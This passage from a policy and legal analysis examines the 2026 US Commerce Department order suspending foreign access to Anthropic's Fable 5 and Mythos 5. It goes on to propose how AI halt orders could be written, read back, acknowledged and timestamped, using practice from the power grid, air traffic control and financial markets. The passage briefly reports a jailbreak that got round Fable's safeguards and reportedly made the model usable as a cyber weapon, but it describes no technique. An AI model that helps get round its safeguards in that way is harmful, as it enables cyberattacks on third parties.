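- Tuesday 9 June: Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to a small group of partners. Both used the same underlying model, but Fable had much stronger safeguards, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026).
- Thursday 11 June: In the evening, Amazon told senior officials that its researchers had found a jailbreak, a way round Fable's safeguards. This timing comes from the newsletter keepingpacenews, in *Lessons Being Learned with Fable*.
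- Friday 12 June: After several phone calls with officials, Anthropic received the letter at 5:21pm Eastern Time. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) complained that the letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that the government had offered only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone late that day.
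- Monday 15 June: Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department.
- Tuesday 16 June: Bloomberg published the letter.
- Tuesday 23 June: Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued the government.
- Friday 26 June: In a second letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted listed organisations and their foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under control. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quoted Lutnick as keeping the right to change the list "at any time".
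- Tuesday 30 June: Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models in the evening, 18 days after imposing them.
- Wednesday 1 July: Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide.

The government says it acted because Anthropic would not. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said officials had asked the company to fix the vulnerability or withdraw the model, and it refused. Rozenshtein (2026) reports this account in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. According to the account, the jailbreak made Fable usable as a cyber weapon, and export control was a last resort. A senior official told FOX Business that the company had claimed Amodei was at a wellness retreat and could not be reached (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

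A source close to Anthropic told the same outlet that there was no retreat, that executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes, and that the company never refused to fix anything. The source said the first caller gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Anthropic later tested eight other models, including some of its own older ones and two from OpenAI, and found that all eight could produce the same exploit demonstration as Fable. It still trained a new classifier that it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases.

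The two accounts conflict mainly over the hours before 5:21pm. On 18 June, four members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, tried to resolve the conflict by asking, in *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026), when officials had first raised their concerns, through what channel, and whether they had given the company the facts and a chance to respond. A note of each call, made at the time and listing the hour and who was on the line, would have answered most of these questions.

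Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that the letter "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. He attributed that evaluation to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the Commerce Department (S&P Global, 2026). The letter to Anthropic had not included any such evaluation.

#### The legal grounds

Mayer Brown describes the two legal grounds Lutnick cited. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department place interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence bodies in certain countries, including China and Russia.

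Lawyers doubted that the second ground fitted the order and that using a model counts as an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* found it odd that Commerce relied on a rule about listed countries to restrict foreign persons everywhere, and noted that the letter did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models enabled. A customer who sends Fable a question never receives the model's weights. BIS itself said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using cloud software remotely is not an export if it involves no transfer of technology or source code.

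In the government's favor, Rozenshtein points out that the regulations define technology to include information necessary to develop or use controlled items, which might cover answers that help someone carry out a cyberattack. Commerce could also argue that a foreign laboratory might collect enough answers to train a copy of the model. But these arguments support restricting some answers or users better than they support banning all foreign access, and the department never had to defend them in court.

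Legion's lawsuit might have forced it to do so. The company, based in San Jose, California, asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, saying the order had cut off its software developers in Canada, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported on 7 July that Legion dropped the case after the government lifted the controls. The court therefore did not rule on whether the order was lawful. Anthropic did not challenge the order, and its lawsuits against the government concern a separate dispute with the Pentagon.

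#### The letter against the ten elements

The letter identified the authority, the legal basis and the addressee, but was less clear about which models it covered. In the sentence that imposed the duty, Lutnick referred to "the Mythos or Fable models", and elsewhere to Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5. The shorter phrase could also cover Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had given to about 50 partners in April, though the company understood the order to mean only the two newer models. Fable 5 returned in July with a new classifier but the same name, and no version number distinguished it from the Fable 5 of 12 June.

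The order required a licence before any foreign person could use the models, but Anthropic publicly described it as an order to suspend foreign access. The practical difference was small because BIS's rules create a presumption that it will deny licence applications under section 744.22.

The effective time is the most puzzling element because accounts of it differ. Two law firm analyses, HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) and Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), state that the government gave Anthropic about 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic wrote that the order took effect immediately. The source who spoke to FOX Business said the 90 minutes was part of a request made in the earlier phone call, which concerned only Fable. The period ended at 6:51pm if it began with the letter, but outsiders cannot tell when it ended if it began with the call. Lutnick's published wording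 begins "Until further notice, you must submit an application" and specifies no hour.

In his letter, Lutnick cited the relevant laws and threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to Bloomberg, which saw a copy (*Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, News Times, 2026). He did explain how to apply for a licence. Press accounts of the letter mention no route of appeal, and the Export Control Reform Act exempts decisions made under the Act from most of the statute that people normally use to challenge US agencies in court.

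The conditions of release were also oral. Fortune (2026) reported that officials told Anthropic they would lift the restrictions once it had addressed their security concerns. Lutnick's withdrawal letter of 30 June listed the company's commitments to detect and address security risks, work with the government on standards for releases, and report malicious activity. The government has the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances change or the company breaks a commitment. Spencer Fane notes that the letter contains no criteria for doing so and no right to a hearing.

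Secrecy made all this worse, because outsiders had only Anthropic's paraphrase of the letter until Bloomberg published it. Just Security had to infer the legal basis from press reports, and correctly named the Export Control Reform Act as the most likely one. Chamberlain Hrdlicka's *The Off Switch*, another law firm's commentary, stated that Anthropic had received only verbal notice and no written order.

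#### Which moments have a public time

| Moment | Public time | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Issue | 12 June | The hour at which Lutnick signed the letter |
| Receipt | 12 June, 5:21pm Eastern | The channel, and whether Commerce's records agree |
| Acknowledgement | None | Whether Anthropic replied to Commerce before announcing that it would comply |
| Execution | Late on 12 June | The hour, and who disabled the models |
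| Effect | None | When the last user lost access, including users on other companies' cloud platforms |
| Verification | None | Whether any official checked |
| Release | 26 June in part; evening of 30 June in full | The hour at which each letter took effect |

Only receipt, of the seven moments, has a public clock time, and that time comes from Anthropic. The company had an interest in publishing it because it showed how little warning the company had. The government may hold better records, but it has published none that would let outsiders check whether Anthropic met a 90-minute deadline.

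Customers' records could fill in part of the table. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5* advised businesses to record when their access ended and which model they used instead. Comparing the earliest and latest cutoff times would show roughly how long the shutdown took, without relying on Anthropic or the government.

### Whether an order should bind only when written and reasoned

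Anthropic argued in its June statement that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a statutory process that is transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". A stricter version would make a halt binding only once the authority had put it in writing and given its reasons.

1. It is fair to punish a company for disobeying an instruction only if the company could know what the instruction was.
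2. People remember phone calls differently, whereas everyone who reads a text sees the same words.
3. An authority may halt a system only within its legal powers, and nobody can check this without knowing the power and the facts it relied on.
4. A halt harms customers who took no part in the conversation and cannot contest reasons that nobody wrote down.
5. Reasons written at the time are better evidence of why an authority acted than explanations it offers afterwards.
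6. Writing the order and its reasons takes so little time that the wait does no serious harm.
7. A halt order should therefore bind only once it is written and reasoned.

The first two premises support putting the order in writing, and the confusion over the 90 minutes is evidence for the second. The next three support giving reasons. They are hard to dispute as general principles, though each has exceptions. For example, Legion was able to sue without knowing the facts behind the order, because it could argue that the law gave Commerce no such power whatever the facts were.

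BIS accepts something like this argument when it accuses a company of breaking the export rules. Its enforcement regulations require it to send the company a charging letter that sets out the essential facts of the alleged violation. A company accused of one unlawful shipment is therefore entitled to more explanation than Anthropic received when it lost two products worldwide. The difference can be defended on grounds of urgency, because a charging letter is meant to punish a past act while a licence requirement is meant to prevent something that may be minutes away, but that defence depends on the sixth premise.

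#### Urgency

Urgency does not explain why the June letter contained no reasons. If the newsletter's timing is right, officials learned of the jailbreak on Thursday evening and the letter arrived almost a day later, so they had time to add a paragraph describing Amazon's finding. They also had the following two weeks to send one.

Under the EU's 2021 regulation on terrorist content online, a platform must remove material within one hour of receiving an order. Even so, the order must contain a sufficiently detailed statement of reasons, the exact web address, information on redress, and the issuing authority's signature and timestamp. The platform must report the time of removal on a standard form. Officials can meet these demands because most of the order form stays the same each time. An AI regulator could likewise fill in the authority, the legal basis and the means of challenge in advance,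 so that its official only has to name the system, state the action required and write two or three sentences of reasons.

However, judging whether a model is dangerous takes longer than recognising a terrorist video, and some emergencies leave no time even to fill in a form. An emergency manager who wants driverless cars off a road as a wildfire approaches should be able to order this by phone. The sixth premise is false in such a case, and a rule that made the spoken order void until someone typed it would be dangerous.

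Even where officials have time to write reasons, a rule that an order without adequate reasons binds nobody would let a company keep its system running while its lawyers argue that three sentences are not adequate. Regulators would respond with long boilerplate that protects the order without informing anyone. But if an order binds whatever its form, officials have no incentive to write reasons at all. The two rules differ in who bears the consequences of missing paperwork. The company should probably bear them for the first few hours, since a wrongful halt of that length usually does less damage than a dangerous system left running, and the authority should bear them after that.

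#### Secrecy

Officials may also fear that a statement of reasons would expose an intelligence source or teach others how to repeat the jailbreak. The leak to Bloomberg within four days suggests that this fear is reasonable. But the government had already described the evidence to Anthropic orally, so it was apparently willing to let the company know. Anthropic also needed the information to fix the weakness.

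An authority can notify the addressee of an order without telling the public everything. It can put sensitive reasons in a sealed annex, dated the same day as the order, and state in the main text that the annex exists. A judge or a cleared inspector could open it later. The terrorist-content regulation similarly lets an authority forbid a platform for six weeks from telling the user about a removal, and extend the ban once by another six weeks. Secrecy can justify withholding reasons from most readers for a time, but the authority should still write them down.

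#### Oral orders confirmed in writing

Several sections of the export regulations let BIS impose a licence requirement orally, provided that a written notice signed by a named senior official follows within two working days. BIS's *Control Policy* (2024) includes this rule for nuclear and missile uses, and BIS also applies it to military uses in countries such as China and Russia. Only that official may give the notice or direct someone else to give it, so a company can ask whether a caller has the authority.

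In BIS's 2024 text, Section 744.22, which Lutnick used against Anthropic, allows "specific notice" without specifying whether a phone call counts, who may make it or when a letter must follow. If officials did ask Anthropic by phone to take Fable down within 90 minutes, the section doesn't settle whether that request was already an order.

The two-day rule would need at least two changes to work for AI systems. It counts working days, so BIS could have confirmed an oral order given on Friday 12 June as late as Tuesday 16 June, leaving millions of users without the service for four days on the basis of a phone call. The rule also sets no consequence if the letter never comes. A better rule would make an oral halt binding at once but end it after 24 hours, weekends included, unless the authority had sent a signed text with at least brief reasons. Fuller reasons could follow within a few days.

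An official who gives an order by phone should state their name, the legal power, the system, the action and the deadline. The company should call back on a number it already holds, because anyone can claim to be from the government, and AI can now imitate an official's voice. Both sides should note the time of the call. The record then needs separate entries for the issue of the oral order and the written one, and the written order should state when the oral order became binding on the company. If the two differ in scope, the written order should apply from the moment it arrives, and the company should not face a penalty for following the oral order until then.

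## Confirming that an instruction was received and understood

Power grid operators and air traffic controllers have the recipient of an instruction repeat it to confirm that it was understood. Much of their practice would suit orders about AI.

### What an acknowledgement proves

People use the word "acknowledged" for several different states, each of which needs its own evidence.

| State | Meaning | Evidence | What may still be wrong |
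|---|---|---|---|
| Delivered | The order has reached the company's address | The delivery service's receipt | Nobody has opened it |
| Read | A person has looked at it | A reply from a named person | The reader has misunderstood it |
| Understood | The reader knows what the company must do | A repetition that the official has checked and confirmed | The company does not intend to obey |
| Accepted | The company has said it will comply | An explicit statement, with a time | The company fails to do it |
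| Refused | The company has said it cannot or will not comply | A statement with the reason | The reason is a bad one |

Automatic read receipts are weak evidence that a person has read an order, because a spam filter or an AI assistant may have opened the message. A company may intend to obey an order that it considers unlawful, but if repeating the order back could later count as agreeing with it, the company's lawyers will tell staff not to repeat it. The reply form should therefore state that the company keeps its right to challenge the order.

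In the invented pharmacy case, the duty manager replied at 09:31 and repeated what the company had to stop. The reply proves that the manager had read the order, but it proves understanding only if someone at the regulator compared the reply with the order. The record should therefore include the regulator's confirmation too.

The trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in 2012 after its staff overlooked a series of warnings. According to the Securities and Exchange Commission's 2013 order against the firm, a technician had failed to copy new software to one of eight servers, which left obsolete code running there. On the morning of 1 August, starting at about 8:01, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned the order-routing system and named the obsolete function. Knight had not designed the emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read such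 messages when they arrived. The market opened at 9:30, and over the next 45 minutes Knight sent it millions of unintended orders.

If the system had required a reply from a named person and phoned someone else after five minutes of silence, Knight would have had over 80 minutes to investigate. The emails were cryptic, so a reader might have replied without understanding the danger, but even then the firm would have known who had seen them. An alert to a mailing list should not count as notice, because nobody on the list is responsible for reading it. An order sent to a company's registered address can count as notice if the law makes the company responsible for watching that address.

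### Three-part communication on the power grid

The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding rules for the high-voltage grid in the United States and much of Canada. NERC's *Operating Personnel Communications Protocols*, the standard known as COM-002, governs spoken instructions between control rooms. In an emergency, the exchange has three parts:

1. The issuer gives the instruction, such as to open a particular circuit breaker.
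2. The recipient repeats it, though not necessarily word for word.
3. The issuer confirms the repetition if it is correct, or gives the instruction again if it is not.

The recipient may also ask the issuer to repeat the instruction. If the recipient does not answer or does not understand, the issuer must take an "alternative action", which the standard does not specify. FERC, the US federal energy regulator, approved this version in 2015.

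Some utilities go further. Snohomish PUD's *Communications*, the working rules of a utility in Washington State, requires the three parts in normal conditions as well as emergencies. Speakers must also give their names and use the 24-hour clock and standard names for equipment. The rules quote NERC's definition of an operating instruction, which excludes discussion of general information or possible options. This distinction would have helped on 12 June 2026, when officials reportedly asked Anthropic by phone to take Fable 5 down within 90 minutes. Under a similar rule, Anthropic could have asked whether the caller was giving a command and then repeated it back.

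COM-002 is weaker when an operator sends one message to many recipients, because the operator needs confirmation from only one. But a grid operator also monitors its network and can often see who has failed to act. A health regulator that ordered 300 pharmacies to stop using an agent would learn nothing about the other 299 from one reply, so it should require an answer from each.

Both sides must keep evidence of an emergency exchange. It can be a time-stamped voice recording, a transcript or an operator's log, and the recipient may also use a statement from the issuer. They must keep most evidence for the current calendar year and the previous one, but voice recordings for only 90 days unless the enforcement body asks for longer. Ninety days is too short for a disputed AI order, because under the same rule Anthropic and the government could have deleted any recordings of the 12 June calls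 by mid-September, long before a court was likely to need them.

### Refusal and inability

NERC's *Transmission Operations* standard (TOP-001) requires power stations and local distributors to carry out a transmission operator's instructions. They may decline only if the action is physically impossible or would violate safety, equipment, regulatory or statutory requirements. They may not decline because of cost or because they believe the operator has misjudged the danger. A company that declines because of one of these requirements must be able to produce a copy of it.

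A company that cannot comply must tell the issuer. In a related standard on instructions from regional coordinators, NERC requires companies to do so "upon recognition" of the problem, so they cannot wait until the deadline has passed to report that they lacked the means to comply.

These rules would also work well for AI. If a system was monitoring patients in intensive care, a hospital could refuse to switch it off until nurses had taken over. But a software company that thought the regulator was exaggerating the risk would have to obey the order and appeal afterwards.

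The recipient of an order may also be only partly unable to carry it out. If a duty like the one in TOP-001 had applied in June, Anthropic would have had to tell the Commerce Department that it could not block only foreign users, and officials could have chosen between a full shutdown and a short delay. Published accounts do not show whether Anthropic and the department discussed this.

The record should show whether the company said it cannot comply with the order or will not, because an authority would respond to the first with a different order and to the second with a penalty. In either case, the record should include the part of the order affected, the reason, when the company recognised the problem and what it did instead. It should also include the authority's reply, since an official who agrees to a substitute measure has in effect changed the order.

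### Read-back in air traffic control

Pilots also repeat controllers' instructions, and researchers have measured how well they do it. *The Outcome of ATC Message Length and Complexity* (Prinzo, Hendrix and Hendrix, 2009) analysed 51 hours of radio traffic from five US centres that direct aircraft between airports. The recordings, made between March and August 2006, covered busy periods with many international flights. The researchers divided each message into topics, such as altitude or speed, and compared the pilot's reply with the controller's words.

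About 71% of the pilots' replies were faulty. In 67.4% of all replies the pilot only left something out, and in another 4.0% the pilot replaced or transposed part of the instruction. Slightly more than 3% of transmissions received no acknowledgment.

The 71% figure makes pilots' understanding look worse than it is, because a pilot can omit a detail and still have understood it. The 4% is a better guide to misunderstanding, although it probably includes some slips of the tongue. Some omissions do leave doubt about what the pilot understood. For example, pilots sometimes answered "Down to two five zero", which could refer to a speed or an altitude.

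Substitutions and transpositions became more common once a message covered two or more topics. Prinzo and colleagues recommended that each message cover at most three topics and that controllers repeat place names, spelling them out if necessary. An AI order with ten elements is far over that limit. An official on the phone should have the company repeat the action, the scope and the deadline one at a time, and leave the legal basis and the means of appeal to the written text.

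Read-back also fails when the sender does not listen. Research on US control towers in the 1990s found errors in 1% or fewer of pilots' read-backs, but controllers left about 40% of those errors uncorrected. If an official says "correct" to a mistaken read-back out of politeness, the record will contain a confirmation of the wrong instruction.

### The controller-pilot data link

Air traffic controllers can also send instructions as text over a data link. Each message has an identifying number, and the pilot's reply includes that number, so it is clear which instruction the pilot is answering. The numbers run from 0 to 63 and then repeat. This is adequate for a flight, but an order about an AI system needs a number that the authority never reuses.

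Pilots answer controllers' text messages with standard replies. "Wilco" means that the crew will comply, "unable" that it cannot, and "standby" that it needs more time. "Roger" means only that the crew received the message. In the European version of this system, the aircraft's equipment also sends an automatic acknowledgement that the message is ready for display. This confirms delivery separately from the crew's answer. The crew then has 100 seconds to reply, and the controller's system waits 120 seconds. If the time runs out, the crew and controller go back to the radio.

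*Analysis of Controller-Pilot Voice Communications* (Lennertz, Cardosi and colleagues, 2017) explains that text prevents errors in hearing and repeating instructions. But a controller can still send the wrong instruction, and a pilot can still misread a correct one. A pilot who misreads an instruction will press the same "wilco" (will comply) button as one who reads it correctly, so the reply is good evidence of acceptance but poor evidence of understanding. A regulator's web form with an "I accept" button would have the same weakness.

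An authority that hears nothing should check that it used the right address before it records a refusal, because its own mistake may explain the silence. Lennertz and colleagues also describe an earlier study of incident reports from the Kansas City region, many of them about lost radio contact. Controllers had caused 36% of the losses by giving the pilot the wrong new frequency or none at all, while pilots' mistakes accounted for 13%.

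An AI regulator needs a list of other contacts to try when no one confirms an order, just as an air traffic controller who cannot reach an airliner can phone the airline and ask it to pass on the correct frequency. The list might include a second executive at the AI company and the cloud company that hosts the model. The record of the order should show each attempt to make contact and its time.

### A misread limit on tool use

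In another invented case, a banking supervisor learns that an AI agent has been paying some small firms' invoices twice, and wants to slow the agent down until people can check every payment by hand. At 14:02 an official phones the company and orders it to limit the agent to 50 payment calls an hour. A call here is a request the agent sends to the bank's software.

The duty engineer assumes that the limit of 50 payment calls an hour applies to each customer, because the company's control panel sets limits that way. The company has 4,000 customers, so the agent could still make 200,000 calls an hour. If the engineer simply repeated the official's wording, the official would confirm it and neither would notice the mistake.

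Instead, the engineer says that the company will set the limit to 50 calls an hour for each customer, or up to 200,000 in total. The official knows nothing about the control panel but can see that 200,000 is far too many, and corrects the order to 50 in total. The engineer repeats this and asks whether a call that pays a batch of 100 invoices counts as one. The official had not thought of batches and changes the limit to 50 payments. The engineer repeats the final version, the official confirms it at 14:11, and the company applies it at 14:20. The written order that follows uses the corrected wording.

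The record should include the mistaken versions too. They show that the order was unclear for nine minutes, which matters if someone later wants to fine the company for payments made in that time. They also give the supervisor a reason to change its standard form.

A pilot should repeat a number exactly, but an engineer should say which setting will change and the most the system could do after the change. COM-002 already allows recipients to use their own words. Explaining the change takes longer than repeating the order word for word, so in an extreme emergency the official may prefer to order a complete halt, which is harder to misunderstand, and work out a narrower limit afterwards.

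### When two orders conflict

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian passenger jet and a DHL cargo plane were approaching each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. A controller in Zurich told the Russian crew to descend. Seconds later, the planes' collision-avoidance systems issued coordinated instructions for the Russian crew to climb and the DHL crew to descend. The Russian crew followed the controller and the DHL crew followed its system, so both planes descended and collided, killing all 71 people on the two planes.

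The Russian crew acknowledged the controller's instruction when it was repeated, but this did not prevent the accident. The controller did not know that the Russian aircraft's collision-avoidance system had issued an instruction to climb, and missed the DHL crew's report that it was descending on its own system's advice.

German investigators could reconstruct the instructions almost to the second, but found that the rules and manuals were incomplete and partly contradictory about which instruction a crew should follow. The International Civil Aviation Organization has since made clear that pilots follow the onboard system and tell the controller, who stops directing the aircraft's path until the pilot reports that the conflict is over.

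AI companies may also receive conflicting orders, though they will usually have more than a few seconds to decide. Suppose the health regulator orders the pharmacy company to delete a faulty dosing model, while a court orders the company to preserve it as evidence. The law that creates these powers has to specify which order the company should obey, because even a perfect record of both orders would not show that. The record should include the rule the company relied on.

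TOP-001 requires the transmission operator to use the strictest limit when operators have different limits for the same part of the grid. This rule would work for AI if one authority allowed 50 payments an hour and another allowed 80, since a limit of 50 satisfies both. It does not help when one order requires deletion and another requires preservation. The strictest order is also not always the safest, because patients may depend on a service that one authority wants to stop.

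Where no rule applies, the company should probably take the step it can reverse. It could withdraw the dosing model from use and lock away a copy, then tell both the regulator and the court at once. The record would need each order's number and time of receipt, which order the company followed, and when each authority learned of the other's order. Without that last entry, an authority could be blamed for insisting on an order it did not know conflicted with another.

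### Whether AI companies and authorities are ready

Read-back works on the grid because the people who use it have practised. COM-002 requires control-room staff to train before they first give or receive such an instruction, and the bodies that issue instructions must review their staff's performance every year. An AI regulator might order a halt only once in several years, so its officials would need to rehearse with the companies. Neither the EU AI Act nor the US state laws on frontier models require such training or oblige a company to repeat an order back.

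AI companies also lack the kind of shared vocabulary that grid operators have for lines and switches, and may disagree about what counts as a tool call or a session. If Anthropic had answered the ambiguous order of 12 June with a list of the exact models it planned to restrict, officials would have had to say whether the older Mythos Preview belonged on it.

In a control room, the person who repeats the instruction can often carry it out themselves. At an AI company, a lawyer may take the call and pass the order to a manager, who passes it to an engineer, and one of them can leave out a phrase such as "in total". The engineer should join the call, or the company should read the order back again once the engineer has it.

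Large AI companies have engineers on call for outages, but those engineers may not be allowed to switch off a major product. The desk that receives orders should be able, at any hour, to reach someone who is. California already requires driverless-car companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. An authority should also test the contact details regularly. TOP-001 requires grid control centres to test their backup data connections every 90 days and to start repairs within two hours if a test fails.

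Some data centres that run AI may soon have part of this system. In July, FERC (2026) told NERC to propose rules by the end of the year for registering sites that use large amounts of power for computing. *Reliability Compliance Update* (Mali, 2026) gives NERC's proposed definition of these sites, which explicitly includes AI training and deployment. According to *NERC Computational Load Update* (Meier, 2026), the August draft of the operating rules would require data centres to obey grid operators' instructions, maintain a line for person-to-person communication, detect when that line fails and train staff to take spoken instructions.

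After the final industry ballot in October, Walton (2026) reported in *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption* that the rules would apply to sites of at least 50 megawatts with a high-voltage connection. NERC sent its proposal to FERC in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

An instruction to use less electricity is not an intervention order, even if it slows a model down. AI law could still adopt the same duties on communication and training. It would need to place them on the company that controls the model, because a data centre's landlord may be able to cut the power to a server without knowing which model is running on it.

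## Timestamps: which clock, how accurate and in what order

In the invented payments case, the official phoned at 14:02 and the company applied the limit at 14:20. The first time would come from the supervisor's phone system and the second from the company's server. The 18-minute gap is accurate only if the two clocks agree, and perhaps nobody has ever compared them.

Timestamps in an order's record have to show when an event happened, which of two events came first, and that a document existed by a certain date. An accurate clock shows when an event happened, but it may not show which of two nearly simultaneous events came first, and a plain counter can sometimes do that better. Neither a clock nor a counter helps if a manager writes a memo in August and dates it June. Catching that takes a signed statement from someone outside the company about when the memo existed.

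### Time zones, offset and drift

Every entry in the record should be in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), which laboratories around the world maintain using atomic clocks. Anthropic received the Commerce Department's letter at 5:21pm Eastern Time on 12 June, which was 21:21 UTC. Local times can be ambiguous. On 1 November 2026, clocks on the US east coast went back from 2am to 1am, so an order recorded as reaching a New York company at 1:30am that day could have arrived at either of two times an hour apart.

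The European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/* (2025) prescribe a format for market data that avoids this. In that format, the letter's arrival would be written 2026-06-12T21:21:00.000000Z, where the Z stands for UTC. The zeros would be misleading because the public time is given only to the minute. The number of decimal places is a timestamp's granularity, not its accuracy, so a server whose clock is four minutes wrong can still print six decimal places.

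A clock's offset is the difference between its reading and UTC at a given moment, and its drift is the rate at which that offset changes. A computer's quartz crystal might run fast by ten parts in a million, which adds up to 0.86 seconds a day.

Most computers correct their clocks over a network, usually with the Network Time Protocol. Suppose a company's server sends a request when its clock reads 0 milliseconds past the minute. The time server receives the request at 230 by its clock and replies at 231, and the reply arrives when the company's clock reads 61. The round trip took 61 milliseconds, of which the time server used 1, so the messages spent 60 milliseconds travelling. If each direction took 30, the request arrived when the company's clock read 30 and the time server's read 230, so the company's clock is 200 milliseconds slow.

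That calculation assumes equal travel times in both directions. If one direction took nearly all of the 60 milliseconds, the estimate would be wrong by almost 30. The error can't exceed half the total travel time, so a company can work out how wrong its clock might be, and should log that figure with the correction.

### Which of two events came first

In the invented pharmacy case, suppose the company's server stamped the engineer's withdrawal of access at 09:52:00.4, and a pharmacy's computer stamped a renewal at 09:52:00.1. If each clock is accurate to within 0.3 seconds, nobody can tell which came first. Timestamps from two clocks prove an order only if they differ by more than the sum of the clocks' uncertainties, which is 0.6 seconds here.

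In 1978, the computer scientist Leslie Lamport described a way to order events without a shared clock. Each machine keeps a counter, now called a logical clock, and adds one for every event. It attaches the current number to each message it sends. A machine that receives a message raises its own counter above the number in the message.

In the pharmacy case, the order might leave the regulator's system with the number 41. When it arrives, the company's access server raises its counter from 12 to 42, then numbers the engineer's withdrawal of access 43. The server then sends a message to the renewal queue, which raises its own counter from 20 to 44. If the queue numbers a renewal 45, it came after the withdrawal, however wrong the clocks were.

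An event with a lower number may still have happened later. The queue's event 20 has a lower number than the withdrawal, but no message had yet linked the two machines, so event 20 may have happened before or after it. A more elaborate version, the vector clock, has each machine keep a list of counters, one for every machine. By comparing the lists recorded with two events, an investigator can tell whether a chain of messages links them or their order is unknown.

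Logical clocks don't help with deadlines, because they don't measure durations. They also miss anything that happens outside the system, such as a phone call, unless someone enters it. The order's reference number can partly make up for this. If the authority includes a random code in the number, any log entry containing that code must have been written after the authority created the code. A plain serial number is weaker evidence, because an engineer could guess the next one.

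### What markets and power grids require

Regulators in older industries have had to decide how accurate a clock must be, and their answers differ by a factor of 10,000.

| Clocks | Largest permitted difference from the reference time |
|---|---|
| EU, fastest trading | 100 microseconds |
| EU, slower electronic trading venues | 1 millisecond |
| EU, trading by voice | 1 second |
| US Consolidated Audit Trail, electronic events | 50 milliseconds |
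| US Consolidated Audit Trail, manual orders | 1 second |
| North American grid, disturbance recorders | 2 milliseconds |

Last year the EU replaced its rule with the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) …/... supplementing Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2025), numbered 2025/1155 according to A&O Shearman's *Technical standards on consolidated tape under MiFIR published in OJ* (2025). It entered into force on 23 November 2025, with some provisions applying only from 2 March 2026, as Agence Europe's *Authorisation, organisational and transparency standards applicable to consolidated tape providers* (2025) reported. The new rule extends clock requirements to firms that publish or consolidate trade data, which must keep their clocks within a millisecond of UTC.

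The 100-microsecond limit applies to high-frequency traders and to venues whose systems answer an order within a millisecond. The European Commission explains that a venue may receive several thousand orders a second, so coarser timestamps would not show the sequence of many of them. Traders who agree a deal by voice are allowed one second because some time passes before anyone records the deal, so a finer clock would not make the record more accurate.

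The US Consolidated Audit Trail is a database in which regulators can follow a securities order from one firm to the next. Its 50-millisecond limit on clock error is set by *6820. Clock Synchronization* (2017), a rule from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers. FINRA proposed that figure in *Regulatory Notice 14-47* (2014) because it wanted to watch high-speed trading more closely, but acknowledged that firms might find 100 or 200 milliseconds easier to meet. The limit was therefore a compromise between closer monitoring and the cost to firms, and it is 500 times looser than the strictest European limit.

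FINRA's tolerance includes the clock's difference from the atomic clock of the US standards institute, the delay in transmitting the time, and drift. Firms must synchronise their clocks before the market opens each day and check them again during the day. A clock that was right at the opening but drifted by ten parts in a million would be 50 milliseconds out after 83 minutes. Firms must also keep a log of these checks for five years, including every time a clock went outside the tolerance. An AI company should keep the same kind of log, because without it nobody can say years later how accurate a timestamp was.

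Both US limits were still in force in May 2026, when the CAT NMS Plan's *Clock Synchronization Certification* (2026) repeated them. They may not last, because the Securities and Exchange Commission invited comments on the audit trail in April 2026 in its *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026).

After the blackout of August 2003 in the United States and Canada, investigators had plenty of timestamped data, but the sources stamped it in different ways and not all their clocks were synchronised. NERC's *Technical Rationale for Reliability Standard PRC-002-5* (2023) cites this as the reason for requiring the grid's disturbance recorders to stay within two milliseconds of UTC. A newer NERC standard, *Disturbance Monitoring and Reporting Requirements for Inverter-Based Resources*, covers solar farms, wind farms and similar plants. It tightens the limit to one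 millisecond for most devices but allows 100 milliseconds for individual inverters and turbines. It took effect in April 2025, with compliance in phases, according to Ianni's *PRC-028 & PRC-029 IPs and Data Submittals*.

Even on one power grid, the accuracy needed depends on how engineers use the data. *Time Synchronization in Electrical Power Transmission and Distribution Systems* (Goldstein, 2018) lists one to three seconds for control-room data, but less than about 1.7 microseconds for devices that locate a fault by timing the electrical wave it sends along the line. The wave travels at close to the speed of light, so it covers about 500 metres in 1.7 microseconds.

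The recorded time of an event can be wrong even when the clock is accurate. NERC's two-millisecond tolerance applies only to the clock, because a breaker takes time to close and the equipment takes time to measure it. The EU requires trading venues and their members to identify exactly where their systems apply timestamps and to show that this point stays the same. This would matter for AI orders too, because a company could timestamp an order either when it reaches the mail server or when a program collects it from the inbox, which might be minutes later.

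### Whose clock should stamp each moment

Most steps in carrying out an AI order involve people, so the timestamps for those steps don't need microsecond accuracy. The accuracies below are suggestions for orders with time limits of minutes or hours.

| Moment | Whose clock | Accuracy | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
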